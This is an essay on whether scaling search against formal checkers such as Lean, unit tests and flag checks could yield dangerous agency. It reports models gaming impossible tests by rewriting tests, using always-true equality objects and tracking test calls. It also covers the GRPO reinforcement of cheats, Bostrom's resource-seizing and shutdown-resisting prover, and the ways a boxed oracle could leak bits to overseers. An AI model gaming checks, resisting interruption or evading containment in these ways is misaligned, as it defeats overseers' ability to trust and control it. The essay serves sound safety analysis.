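# Can scaling search against formal checkers produce dangerous agency?

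## What a formal checker is, and what it means to scale search against one

A formal checker is a program that accepts or rejects a candidate by fixed mechanical rules, with no human or learned judgement. The candidate can be a mathematical proof, a piece of software, or any string of characters. Such checkers matter in AI because a computer can check millions of candidates without anyone reading them. Developers use the results to pick good answers from many attempts and to train models. A training reward computed by a mechanical check is called a verifiable reward.

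Scaling search means using more computation to find candidates that the checker accepts. This usually yields more accepted candidates, but its effect on the system doing the searching is much less clear. The safety concern is agency, which means choosing actions for their effects on the world in pursuit of an outcome, across varied circumstances. A system that is very good at this and pursues an outcome nobody wanted is dangerous. Whether enough search could turn a tool for finding proofs or programs into such a system depends a good deal on the checker and on how the search uses the extra computation.

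### One small theorem in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant: software in which people write proofs as code and the computer checks them step by step. Take the theorem that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Propositions and Proofs*, a textbook chapter, has a one-line proof, which looks like this with the variables written in:

```
example (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
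  And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The top line is the claim that, for any two propositions p and q, a proof `h` of "p and q" gives a proof of "q and p". The bottom line is the proof. `And.right h` extracts the proof of q from `h`, `And.left h` extracts the proof of p, and `And.intro` combines them into a proof of "q and p".

Lean treats every proposition as a type, much as ordinary programming languages have types for whole numbers and text. A proof of the proposition is an expression of that type, so Lean checks a proof by working out the expression's type and comparing it with the type in the claim. The expression above has type "q and p", so it passes. Swapping `And.left` and `And.right` changes its type to "p and q", so the check fails, though a human reader would probably accept it.

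The kernel is the small core of the proof assistant that makes this comparison. According to the Lean Language Reference, the official manual, it only checks proof terms, which are proofs spelled out in full like the one above. Mathematicians rarely write long proof terms by hand. They write tactics, short commands that run some automation and build a piece of the term. If a buggy tactic builds a bad term, the kernel rejects it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernels, calls this design the de Bruijn criterion, meaning that one can believe a proof by relying on a small checker applied to it, regardless of how the search went. Rocq, another proof assistant, divides the work the same way, as Rocq Prover's *Core language* explains. This division of work is attractive for AI because the kernel's verdict means the same thing whether the proof comes from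 a mathematician, a neural network or a random generator.

Acceptance shows only that the term proves the formal statement from whatever axioms are in force. No kernel can check whether the formal statement captures what its author had in mind. A user can also add a false axiom. The textbook chapter shows a user declaring, as an axiom, that the proposition `False` has a proof, after which Lean accepts a proof that 1 = 0. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends listing every axiom behind a theorem and checking that only Lean's three standard ones appear. The kernel itself can also have soundness bugs, which are flaws that let a proof checker accept a proof of something false. Lean has had such bugs, including one that the Lean Language Reference describes as exploitable even under its strictest recommended procedure.

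### Weaker checkers: test suites and flags

A test suite is a list of inputs, each paired with the output a correct program should give. The checker runs the candidate program on each input and accepts it if every output matches. It does not test the program on any other input.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) illustrate the gap with a function that should check whether a number is prime. They change a test so that it requires the function to return "false" for 7. A correct function now fails, but adding a line that handles 7 as a special case makes it pass. The task is impossible, meaning that it has no legitimate solution, so any solution the checker accepts must exploit a flaw. The pass rate on the altered tests therefore measures how often cheating occurs.

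Wrong programs can pass tests that nobody has tampered with. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed the standard tests of two coding benchmarks and ran them against much larger hidden test sets. Some failed, and programs from weaker models failed more often. Stroebl and colleagues class unit tests as "imperfect" verifiers and proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers, meaning that they never accept a wrong answer. Given the soundness bugs, "oracle" is too generous, but proof checkers are still much more reliable than unit tests.

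A flag check is cruder still. In a capture-the-flag hacking exercise, the organisers hide a secret string, the flag, inside a computer system and ask contestants to break in and retrieve it. The checker compares the submitted string with the stored one. This comparison is hard to get wrong, but it doesn't show how the contestant got the flag. A contestant who exploits the intended vulnerability submits the same string as one who finds the flag in a stray log file or steals the organisers' answer sheet. ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, uses this kind of check.

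The kernel checks the entire argument, a test suite checks a program's behaviour only on chosen inputs, and a flag check looks only for a trace that success should leave.

### Proofs sit still, programs act

A proof term and a program under test also differ in what they can do while being checked, and for questions about agency this may matter more than reliability. A proof term is inert data. The kernel reads it, computes some types and returns a verdict. Unless the kernel has a bug, the term cannot open a file or send a message. The checker has to execute a program under test, however, and the running program can do anything its permissions allow, including interfering with the checker.

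Zhong and colleagues saw models exploit this. Some rewrote the test files despite explicit instructions not to. Others returned an object whose equality comparison is always true, so that it counted as equal to any expected output, or wrote functions that counted how often the tests had called them and changed their answers accordingly. None of these tricks has an equivalent in a proof term.

The file that a person or a model submits to Lean is source code, which Lean has to translate into proof terms before the kernel can check them. This translation, called elaboration, can run arbitrary input and output operations, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, so an untrusted file can act on the machine that processes it. To guard against this, the manual describes a tool called comparator, which builds the submitted file inside a sandbox and exports the bare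 proof term. Outside the sandbox, comparator then checks that term against a trusted copy of the theorem statement, in the strictest mode with several independently written kernels. The manual recommends this for any proof that may be malicious, explicitly including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Only the exported term is inert, and a laboratory has to do extra work to obtain it.

### Four ways to spend more computation

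A system's policy is the part that proposes the next step or candidate, and it is now usually a trained neural network. The simplest way to scale search is to draw more samples from an unchanged policy. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) did this with language models, using up to 10,000 attempts per problem. A small model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, another model went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

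Tree search uses the computation to explore steps within a proof. After each tactic, Lean returns what remains to be shown, so a search program can keep many partial proofs open and extend the more promising ones. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) gives results for one prover used both ways. It solved 48.8% of MiniF2F, a benchmark of formalised mathematics problems, with 64 complete attempts per problem, and 55.0% with a tree search budget of 3,200 expansions. Whole proofs and search expansions are different units, so these results are little evidence of which method uses less computation.

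A model can also work longer on a single attempt by reasoning at length, running code, reading the error messages and trying again. When Zhong and colleagues allowed repeated submissions with feedback, the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and cheating on one set of impossible variants rose from 33% to 38%. Tool use also matters because, even if the proof the kernel checks is inert, a model that works in a terminal to find it takes real actions along the way.

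The fourth option is to train the policy on what the checker accepted, so that it proposes better candidates in the next round of search. Of the four, only this option changes the system permanently.

### The arithmetic of sampling

Suppose a checker has a flaw, and each attempt has a chance e of hitting it. A single attempt misses with probability 1 − e. If the attempts are independent, all N of them miss with probability (1 − e)^N, and so at least one hits with probability

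1 − (1 − e)^N.

With e at one in a million:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

A flaw that a team would never find in ordinary testing is almost certain to turn up in ten million attempts, and this doesn't depend on the model having any intelligence or intent. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible sequence a non-zero probability will solve every problem, given unlimited samples. By the same reasoning, it will also find every exploit that it could write down.

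If the checker has no flaw that the candidates can express, e is zero and more sampling does nothing. Even a probability that is non-zero in principle can be too small for any practical sampling budget to matter. When Brown and colleagues ran the Pythia family of language models on the same competitive programming problems, no model solved any of them in 10,000 attempts.

Whether finding an exploit matters depends on how often honest solutions turn up. Let s be the chance that one attempt solves the task legitimately. If the search stops at the first accepted candidate, that candidate is an exploit with probability e / (s + e), however many attempts are allowed. This is the core of Stroebl and colleagues' argument that more sampling gets more answers past an imperfect checker but cannot make an accepted answer more trustworthy. When they penalized wrong answers that passed, the best number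 of attempts was often below ten, even with free computation.

The ratio also shows that exploits make up a larger share of first acceptances on harder tasks. With e still at one in a million, about 0.1% of first acceptances are exploits when s is one in a thousand, and 99.9% are when s is one in a billion. On an impossible task s is zero, so every accepted candidate exploits the flaw. This matters because people tend to reserve their largest search budgets for very hard problems.

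### How training changes the odds

In all of this e stays fixed. Training moves it. A widely used method is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy produces a group of attempts, and each attempt gets a reward. The method then computes an "advantage" for every attempt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

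Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The original work scored answers with a learned reward model, but a formal checker can supply the reward instead. Kim and Yun set the reward for the whole proof to 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise, and add further signals for individual tactics.

Now suppose the policy makes eight attempts at an impossible task. Seven fail and score 0, and one cheats and scores 1. The mean is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, about 0.331. The cheat gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, about +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.125 / 0.331, about −0.38. (The standard deviation here divides by the group size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by one less than the group size gives +2.47 and −0.35.) An attempt that correctly reported that the task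 was impossible would also get −0.38.

Training reinforces a cheat more strongly when it is rare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that advantages are higher on questions where nearly all answers fail or nearly all succeed, because the standard deviation there is small. A lone success in a group of G gets an advantage of √(G − 1). *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, in which a lone cheat would get about +7.9. Training still favors cheating once it is common. When seven of the eight attempts cheat, each cheat gets +0.38 and the one honest attempt gets −2.65.

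An advantage of +2.65 raises e, but not necessarily by a factor of 2.65. The size of the change depends on the learning rate, and GRPO limits how far one update can move the policy, but updates accumulate. If training raised e from one in a million to one in a thousand, the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts hits the flaw would rise from 0.1% to 63%. The same advantage applies to every token of the attempt, so training also reinforces whatever reasoning led up to the exploit.

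If all eight attempts score 0, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and training has nothing to reinforce. A small constant in the denominator, which *OR Else* (2026) includes in its version of the formula, prevents division by zero. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) treats the lack of signal as a weakness of the method on hard problems, since groups in which most attempts fail offer little guidance. On impossible tasks, it gives temporary protection against learning to cheat. If e is one in a million, a group of eight contains a cheat about eight times in a million, so the first cheat should take around 125,000 groups to appear, and until then training on the task only samples attempts without reinforcing any.

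Some evidence suggests that GRPO mostly amplifies what a policy can already do. *DeepSeekMath* found that training made the correct answer win more often in a majority vote over many samples, but did not increase the share of problems for which at least one sample was correct. If exploits behave like correct answers, training should reinforce exploits the policy can already sample much more readily than it produces new ones. This result comes from a 7-billion-parameter model trained in 2024 on a fairly narrow set of mathematics questions, so it is weak evidence about the much larger training runs of 2026.

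### Three things that could come out

The system may stay narrow, with its competence and information confined to one domain. For example, a Lean prover might become superhuman at choosing tactics but have no information about anything else, including the existence of computers.

Another possible outcome is that the search produces general strategic reasoning, meaning planning that carries over to tasks unlike those in training, together with situational awareness. Situational awareness is a system's knowledge that it is an AI in training, under test or in deployment, and its use of that knowledge. This is the outcome that would count as dangerous agency, particularly if the system pursued high scores by any available means.

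Or the system may exploit the checker without having either of these. Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend, and it does not require any concept of a reward. If a random program generator happened to emit the line about the number 7, it would pass the altered test, and GRPO would reinforce that output too.

We can't tell from an accepted candidate whether luck or a plan produced it, since the text would be the same. Behaviour under changed conditions is more informative. Zhong and colleagues varied the instructions on impossible programming tasks. With loose wording, GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, cheated up to 92% of the time. When the instructions told it to stop and report any flawed tests, it cheated 1% of the time, and the wording made no significant difference to its scores on ordinary tasks. The same instruction reduced cheating by o3, another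 OpenAI model, only to 33%. Blind search would not respond to the change in wording, so luck is a poor explanation of the cheating. This is still far from situational awareness, because a model has to understand the task to follow the instruction but doesn't have to know that it is an AI being tested.

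## The imagined machine that must prove the Riemann hypothesis

Long before any machine could find an interesting proof, people worried that a proof-seeking machine could become dangerous. The best-known version of this worry is a story about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which has consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out. A proof found with AI settled the conjecture in November 2026.

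In the story, someone gives a very capable machine the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis. The machine works out that more hardware would improve its chances, so it takes over the world's computers and then turns everything else within reach into more of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tells a version in *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the machine rebuilds the whole Solar System as "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. The machine uses even the people who wanted the answer as raw material, though nobody made it hostile to them. Extra resources help with almost any goal, so machines with very different goals can all end up seizing resources, a tendency Bostrom calls instrumental convergence.

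### Where the story comes from

Most writers credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI Laboratory, but the evidence is second-hand. They usually cite a sentence in the 2003 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which reports that Minsky once suggested a program for solving the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

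The story had appeared in writing two years earlier, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), as the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". This version already used the Solar System instead of the Earth, and it did not mention Minsky. Yudkowsky introduced it as a variant of one of the failures people asked about most often, so it was probably circulating by then.

The closest thing to a first-hand account concerns chess rather than the Riemann hypothesis. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) recalls a conversation from about 1990, when Minsky chaired Drexler's doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of converting the resources of the universe into computers. A short reference page on the Alignment Forum, *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, which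 seems about right.

The argument is much the same whether the example is chess or the Riemann hypothesis. Neither problem refers to the physical world, but the computers that work on them are part of it.

### What the story takes for granted

The machine in the story has a goal about the world, though the goal sounds purely mathematical. Nothing a machine does can change whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists. To have a reason to seize computers, the machine must care about something its actions can change, such as whether it ever obtains a proof. It must also care about this so much more than anything else that it ignores the side effects.

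In 2001, Yudkowsky thought there were two ways an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis could end up dismantling the Solar System. An AI that served people's requests might not look far enough ahead to notice that this would inconvenience them. He considered this unlikely, because an AI capable of the dismantling should also be capable of noticing, and smaller mistakes of the same kind should show up in the laboratory first. The other way was for its builders to make the proof its top goal, perhaps its only one, which he wrote would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". Such an AI would lack the context in which a person wants a proof, including that someone should be left to read it.

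Developers now do something that looks uncomfortably similar when they train a prover with a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. That reward includes nothing else people value. But a reward is a rule for adjusting a network, and the adjusted network may not have getting the reward as a goal, or have any goals at all. The Riemann story was written about AIs whose designers specify their goals directly, so we can't infer from it what a network learns from being rewarded for proofs.

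*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* points out that a machine with a "once-off" goal, such as finding a proof, has no further reason to keep itself in existence after achieving it. Bostrom's answer is that a sensible reasoner never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded. Suppose the machine puts the chance that its proof is wrong at one in a billion, perhaps because of a soundness bug. Building another planet's worth of computers to recheck the proof might cut that to one in ten billion. The gain is only 0.0000000009, but if nothing else matters to the machine, any gain is worth having. If it gave even a slight weight to leaving the planet alone, say one part in a hundred million, it would stop. The scenario therefore requires a machine that gives practically no weight to anything except its goal.

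The scenario also requires the machine to know that computers exist, that matter can be turned into computers and that people might object. Finally, the machine needs some way to act. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of Bostrom's book, lists as a separate premise that the system has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on Earth under its control. A prover that can only output a proof term has no obvious way to gain control of physical resources such as a factory.

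Some people would reply that any machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would have all this anyway. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, told Scientific American, in *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, that he would not want to meet an AI capable of the proof, and that mathematicians' jobs would be the least of our problems. This treats mathematical ability as a sign of general power, which may be a fair guess about a system that learned mathematics along with everything else, but the story gives no reason to believe it of a system that learned only mathematics.

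### A search that manages itself

The Riemann story begins with an agent. Bostrom makes a separate argument in the *Superintelligence* chapter that covers tool AIs, and it is more relevant to scaling search because it doesn't begin with an agent. Bostrom uses "tool AI" to mean a system that nobody designed to show goal-directed behaviour.

Bostrom supposes that programmers want software to solve problems they can't solve themselves, so they write down a criterion for a good solution and let the software search for something that meets it. A prover that uses Lean to check its proofs fits this description exactly. One danger is that the search returns something that meets the criterion but does harm when people use it. In a search over programs, the result could even be an agent. The other danger arises during the search.

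The argument starts from the observation that a sophisticated search will manage itself. This is true but not alarming, since a tree search for Lean proofs already selects which partial proofs to extend.

Bostrom then supposes that the software plans its search, deciding where to look first, what data to gather and how to use the available computation. Again this seems fine, since a system facing a very hard theorem would do well to put some of its effort into planning the rest.

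The software needs a way to compare plans, and a natural one is the probability that a plan leads to a solution in the time allowed. As with plain sampling, using more computation to make ten thousand times as many attempts can turn a 0.1% chance of success into near certainty. Even the cleverest ordering of the attempts is unlikely to help as much. Being switched off halfway lowers the chance of success because it leaves fewer attempts. So if the software considers plans that begin with getting more computers, or with stopping people from interrupting it, those plans will score well.

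The weak point of the argument is its "if" clause. The scheduler in a tree search chooses among branches. With a budget of 3,200 expansions, it can divide them among the branches, but it cannot choose to obtain another 3,200, even if doing so would score well on its criterion. To find a plan like that, the software would have to search over actions in the world and be able to predict their effects. Bostrom writes that such creative plans come into view once the software's abilities are high enough, but getting better at choosing branches does not add to the options available.

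In Bostrom's last step, the software carries out the plan, which requires an output that affects something outside the search. A program that can only send tactics to Lean could in principle find a plan to buy a data center, but it would have no way to place the order.

Bostrom's argument describes well what a capable planner would do if it had broad options and knew enough to use them, but it doesn't explain how a search would get those options or that knowledge. Often the developers supply both, for instance by letting a language model trained on internet text look for proofs in a terminal. In that case his reasoning applies fairly directly.

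### Does a constraint solver show any sign of agency?

When the AI researcher Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book discussed tool AIs, one participant drew on experience with constraint solvers. These programs look for values that satisfy a list of conditions, such as a timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once. The participant was pretty sure that no agent would emerge while a solver was running. One can pause a solver, inspect its state and predict exactly what it will do next, even though its final answer is hard to predict. It seemed to the participant that only searches people can't see into, such as those using neural networks, could produce agents.

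This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that all powerful search is agency in disguise, because solvers have become far more powerful over the decades and are no closer to having goals. It is less reassuring about modern theorem provers, because their policies are neural networks, which are worrying by the participant's own test. The emphasis on transparency also seems slightly misplaced. The solver is safe mostly because all it can do at each step is assign a value to a variable. An opaque solver limited to the same steps would be about as harmless, although someone could still use the timetable it produced unwisely.

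Others in the group disagreed about what a tool is. One held that Google Maps has a goal of sorts, which is to make the pixels on a screen show the shortest route, and that it has no preferences about anything else in the world. Another thought the important feature of a tool is that it does nothing until instructed. In an earlier week's discussion, *Superintelligence 15*, Grace had drawn a more useful distinction between goal-directedness, the extent to which a system acts on preferences rather than just following rules, and oversight, the extent to which people have a continuing say in what it does. A large proof search can run for weeks with very little oversight and still have almost no goal-directedness. Scaling search clearly tends to reduce oversight, since nobody can watch millions of attempts, but it is harder to tell whether it also affects goal-directedness.

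### Armstrong's tool that recommends an agent

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, thought a tool could lead to an agent even if it never took an action itself. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong imagines a tool AI asked to find the best plan for achieving some goal with the resources its controller has. The AI is one of those resources, and probably the most powerful, so for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect of a complicated plan, or people could end up consulting the tool so often that it effectively makes the decisions.

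A commenter objected that a user can tell a tool to do something finite and stop. If the instruction is to make a million paperclips and stop, creating an agent that keeps making them would disobey it. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't limit what the plan contains. The tool can stop as instructed after recommending something that keeps running for years.

Armstrong seems right about this, though "want" in the title overstates the argument, which requires only that the tool rank plans correctly and that a person then follow the top one. Armstrong also acknowledged that the result was certain only in a toy setup and that applying it to real systems would be a much longer project.

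The argument matters for formal checkers mainly because it fails for them. If the request is for a Lean proof of a fixed statement, Lean's kernel would reject "turn me into an agent" because it isn't a proof of that statement. Armstrong's tool is dangerous because it gives advice about the world, and no mechanical rule can decide whether advice is good. Restricting a system to answers that a kernel can check therefore removes this danger, but it also removes most of the reasons people had for wanting a superintelligent adviser.

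### An oracle that can only output 0 or 1

Yudkowsky later considered an extreme form of that restriction in a dialogue about a "Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle". Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a standard set of axioms for mathematics. In the dialogue, Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who argues Yudkowsky's side, keeps finding ways it could do harm.

Alice first puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob replies that something much smarter than us may find strategies we haven't thought of. She adds three layers of simulation and tells the AI nothing about its hardware or humans, and Bob suggests it could learn a lot by looking at its own code. She limits the answer to a few bits, and he points out that the timing of the answer also carries information. When she fixes the timing and proposes to ask only which of two policies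 is better for humanity, Bob says that even this answer could steer the future towards a hostile AI.

Finally, Alice has the AI prove, in ZF, theorems that people chose in advance. A verifier checks the proofs and outputs 0 or 1, after which thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work.

This design is much safer than the earlier ones. The AI doesn't choose the question, and no person reads the proof, so the AI can't use it to persuade anyone. If the verifier is sound, the AI also can't get a 1 for a false theorem. The worst it can do with its answer is withhold a proof it has found. No one could tell from the output, because a 0 would look the same if the theorem were unprovable or too hard.

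The AI's remaining freedom is small for one theorem but grows with use. An AI that could prove all of 20 chosen theorems could produce any of about a million patterns of 0s and 1s by choosing which proofs to hand over. In practice, mathematicians would also want to read the proof, and a one-megabyte proof file holds about eight million bits. The AI couldn't choose many of those bits freely, because the proof has to be valid, but there are usually many valid ways to write one. Soundness bugs weaken the guarantee further. Ordinary use of Lean is thus much less secure than Alice's final design, though still far more restricted than a chat with an oracle.

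Bob has agreed that the box might be safe, but he calls it useless, meaning that it wouldn't do anything decisive about the danger from other AIs. Alice suggests that it could settle whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He concedes that it would advance some areas of mathematics by decades. But at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on the theory of safe AI, most of the effort went into thinking up the right theorems. The researchers almost never had an exact statement whose provability stayed in doubt for more than perhaps a week. Bob thinks the box would have put their work ahead by a week or a month.

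Alice then asks whether the box could also suggest the theorems, perhaps for something like the design of a "tiling" agent, an AI that can build successors and trust them to keep its goals. This worries Bob again. If the system proposes a framework for AI and proves a theorem about it, the theorem can be true while the framework still contains a trap that the theorem doesn't cover. The verifier wouldn't catch the trap, because it checks only the proof. Choosing the statement also lets the system send a lot of information to the people who would build the next AI.

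This part of the dialogue holds up well. It draws a line between having a system prove statements that people chose and having the system choose them, and laboratories can observe that line. They will be tempted to cross it, though, because a system that formulates its own conjectures is much more useful to a mathematician.

The charge of uselessness is more open to dispute. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on mathematical theories of agents, took the success of DeepMind's AlphaProof as evidence that building AI proof assistants is a good way to reduce AI risk. She thinks that good enough assistants could greatly speed up that research and might decide whether it succeeds. She agrees with Yudkowsky that much of the work is a search for the right formalizations, but considers proofs critical to that search. They therefore disagree largely about how much waiting for proofs slows down the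 rest of the work. Kosoy's view seems more plausible if proofs become very easy to produce, since one quick way to discover that a definition is wrong is to see which expected results don't follow from it.

Kosoy's condition is that the project be safety-conscious and keep its methods private, and she said explicitly that she was not endorsing such work at DeepMind. Others in the discussion replied that methods for building better provers would probably end up in general-purpose models, and that a project without a big company behind it might not be able to afford the computation. If they are right, what developers learn from building a harmless prover can still contribute to less harmless systems.

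### Could a system learn about the world from mathematics alone?

Everything so far suggests that a pure prover would need knowledge of the world to be dangerous as an agent. Participants in two online discussions of theorem-proving AI disagreed about whether a prover could get any such knowledge.

One side thought that a system trained only on mathematics doesn't even have to know that there is a world. One participant said that nobody expects it to derive physical reality from the Peano axioms, the basic axioms of arithmetic. Drexler argues more generally that no amount of reasoning from formal knowledge will produce contingent facts, meaning facts that could have been otherwise. A superintelligence with no samples of human language could not guess whether to write a dictionary of Chinese, English or Klingon. Reasoning alone could not produce the mass of the electron either. A specific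 plan for acting on the outside world has to contain many such facts, so a system without them can't have such a plan. Drexler lists superintelligent theorem provers among the systems that could be both powerful and narrow.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, reaches a compatible conclusion by a different argument. He argues that Bostrom's catastrophe depends on an agent rapidly improving its predictions of its environment by modifying itself. He then uses a Bayesian model of reasoning to show that self-modification alone can achieve only so much, because better algorithms get more out of the data but can't replace data the system never received.

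The opposing side replied that a real prover is exposed to more than axioms. It runs on a physical computer, which people have never learned to secure against other people, let alone against something smarter running on the machine itself. Its developers will measure more than its proof scores, log in to debug it, and have to communicate with it to get anything useful from it. They argued that to attack from this position, the prover would need to know about the software it was running in, but not about unrelated things like how to snowboard. Another participant worried that preferences about theorems might generalize during training into preferences about the world, which the system could then act on using whatever information leaked in.

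Leaks of information about the outside world are a real problem. Drexler concedes that some tasks carry significant information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world, and that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could infer from informal samples. Training data described as "only mathematics" also rarely contains only mathematics. The files of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, include authors' names and English comments, and a timeout from the checker carries a little information about the hardware it runs on. As a precaution, Drexler suggests restarting the system from a saved copy so that what it picks up on one task doesn't accumulate. One forum participant, who thought it feasible to train on programming as well as mathematics, proposed removing variable names and other clues to human life.

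But a prover can have access to a clue without learning to use it. Training strengthens whatever leads to accepted proofs, and knowing that a Mathlib author is a person in some city doesn't help get a proof accepted. Bugs in the checker are the exception, because exploiting one does help. A prover could learn that a certain strange expression always passes, which would be a serious fault, but it could learn this without knowing what a computer is or that anyone is watching.

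The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. The main defender of mathematics-only training claimed only that a prover somewhat better than humans could be safer than a general system that knows about computers and people, and left open what a vastly more capable agent might infer. That claim seems right, but it covers only systems trained on mathematics alone. A language model trained on internet text before it is trained to prove theorems has already learned about data centers, passwords and the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe.

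## Exhaustive search through all programs, in theory

In theory, a search that starts with no training data can still find a general problem-solver. The computer scientist Leonid Levin described such a search in 1973. It runs every possible program for a while and passes their output to a checker, so the user only needs to know how to recognise a solution. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) points out that one could prove a theorem by going through all possible proofs without ever studying mathematics.

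Some programs never stop, so the search can't wait for each one to finish before starting the next. Levin's solution was to run them all in phases and give longer programs less time. In the schedule from a blog post by Piepenbrock (2020), a program of length l gets 2^i × 2^−l steps in phase i. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps, an 8-bit program gets 4 and a 10-bit program gets 1. Phase 11 doubles the steps for each of these programs and adds the 11-bit programs.

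The usual version requires that no program be the beginning of another, which guarantees that the shares 2^−l add up to at most 1. Phase i then takes at most 2^i steps in total. A program of length L that needs t steps gets enough time once 2^i reaches 2^L × t, and all the earlier phases together cost less than that phase can. So the search finds the program's answer after about

2^L × t

steps, give or take a small constant factor.

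### Why a general solver can come first

In this formula, one extra bit of length costs as much as a doubling of the running time. Suppose that two programs solve the same problem:

| Program | Length | Running time | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct solution | 400 bits | 2^20 steps | 2^420 steps |
| General problem-solver | 300 bits | 2^90 steps | 2^390 steps |

The general solver takes 2^70 times as long to run, but it is 100 bits shorter, which cuts the search time by a factor of 2^100. The search therefore reaches it 2^30 (about a billion) times sooner. The checker tests only the answer, so the search can return a general solver even though nobody asked for one.

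These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether a good general problem-solver fits into 300 bits, which is about 38 characters of text. The solver would need a real method rather than blind guessing, because in 2^90 steps it could try at most 2^90 answers, and Levin's search would have found any answer on a list that short much sooner, through a program that simply printed it. But a program, such as a constraint solver, can have a real method without being an agent.

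Neither search is feasible in practice. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 elementary operations since it began. The direct solution's 2^420 steps are about 2.7 × 10^126, nearly three million times that limit. The general solver's 2^390 steps are about 2.5 × 10^117, which is below the limit but still a 400th of all the computation the universe could have done. A supercomputer doing 10^18 steps a second would need 39 years for 2^90 steps, and in that many steps Levin's search would not even start running any program longer than 90 bits, or about 11 characters.

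### What learning changes

This should not reassure us about trained systems, which can use what they have learned to shorten the search. Achille and Soatto call the factor 2^L "astronomically large" and treat learning as the way to shrink it. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data shares with the solution. By that formula, if past data contained 380 of the direct solution's 400 bits, the search could shrink from 2^420 steps to about 2^40, which an ordinary computer can complete in under an hour.

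Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, adapted Levin's idea to tree search. Their algorithm replaces 2^−l with the probability that a policy gives to a sequence of steps, and it always expands the partial solution with the lowest ratio of depth to probability. They prove that it reaches a solution after at most

depth / probability

expansions. Dividing by probability alone would not be enough, because the search could follow an endless chain of likely steps and never get to a less likely solution.

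If the policy gives each correct step of a 20-step proof a 1% chance, the whole proof has a probability of 10^−40, and the bound is 2 × 10^41 expansions. The bound falls to about 21 million at 50% per step and about 165 at 90%. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses the same rule and bound with a language model's probabilities, so this is close to how people now search.

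Learning also removes the reason to expect search to find a general solver first. Levin's search reaches short programs early because it gives them a larger share of the time. A policy trained on Lean proofs tries likely tactics early, and "write a general problem-solver" isn't one of its moves. What it finds first depends on its training and can't be predicted from program length.

Achille and Soatto suggest that more computation could work against general reasoning. They argue that a model with unlimited resources and a reward signal can behave like a "savant", solving tasks by brute force without learning strategies it could use elsewhere. Only a system under pressure to save time has to learn. This is a useful corrective to the idea that scaling always produces insight, but real developers pay for every hour of computation, so they always have a reason to save time.

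### The malign universal prior

Unlike Levin's search, Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, an idealised method of prediction from the 1960s, does not penalise programs for running time. It gives every program a weight of 2^−length, and the probability of a string of bits is the total weight of the programs that print it. To predict what follows 0101, one compares the total for 01010 with the total for 01011. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) sets out two well-known problems: the prior's predictions depend on the programming language chosen, and no computer can calculate them, so no AI system could use this prior.

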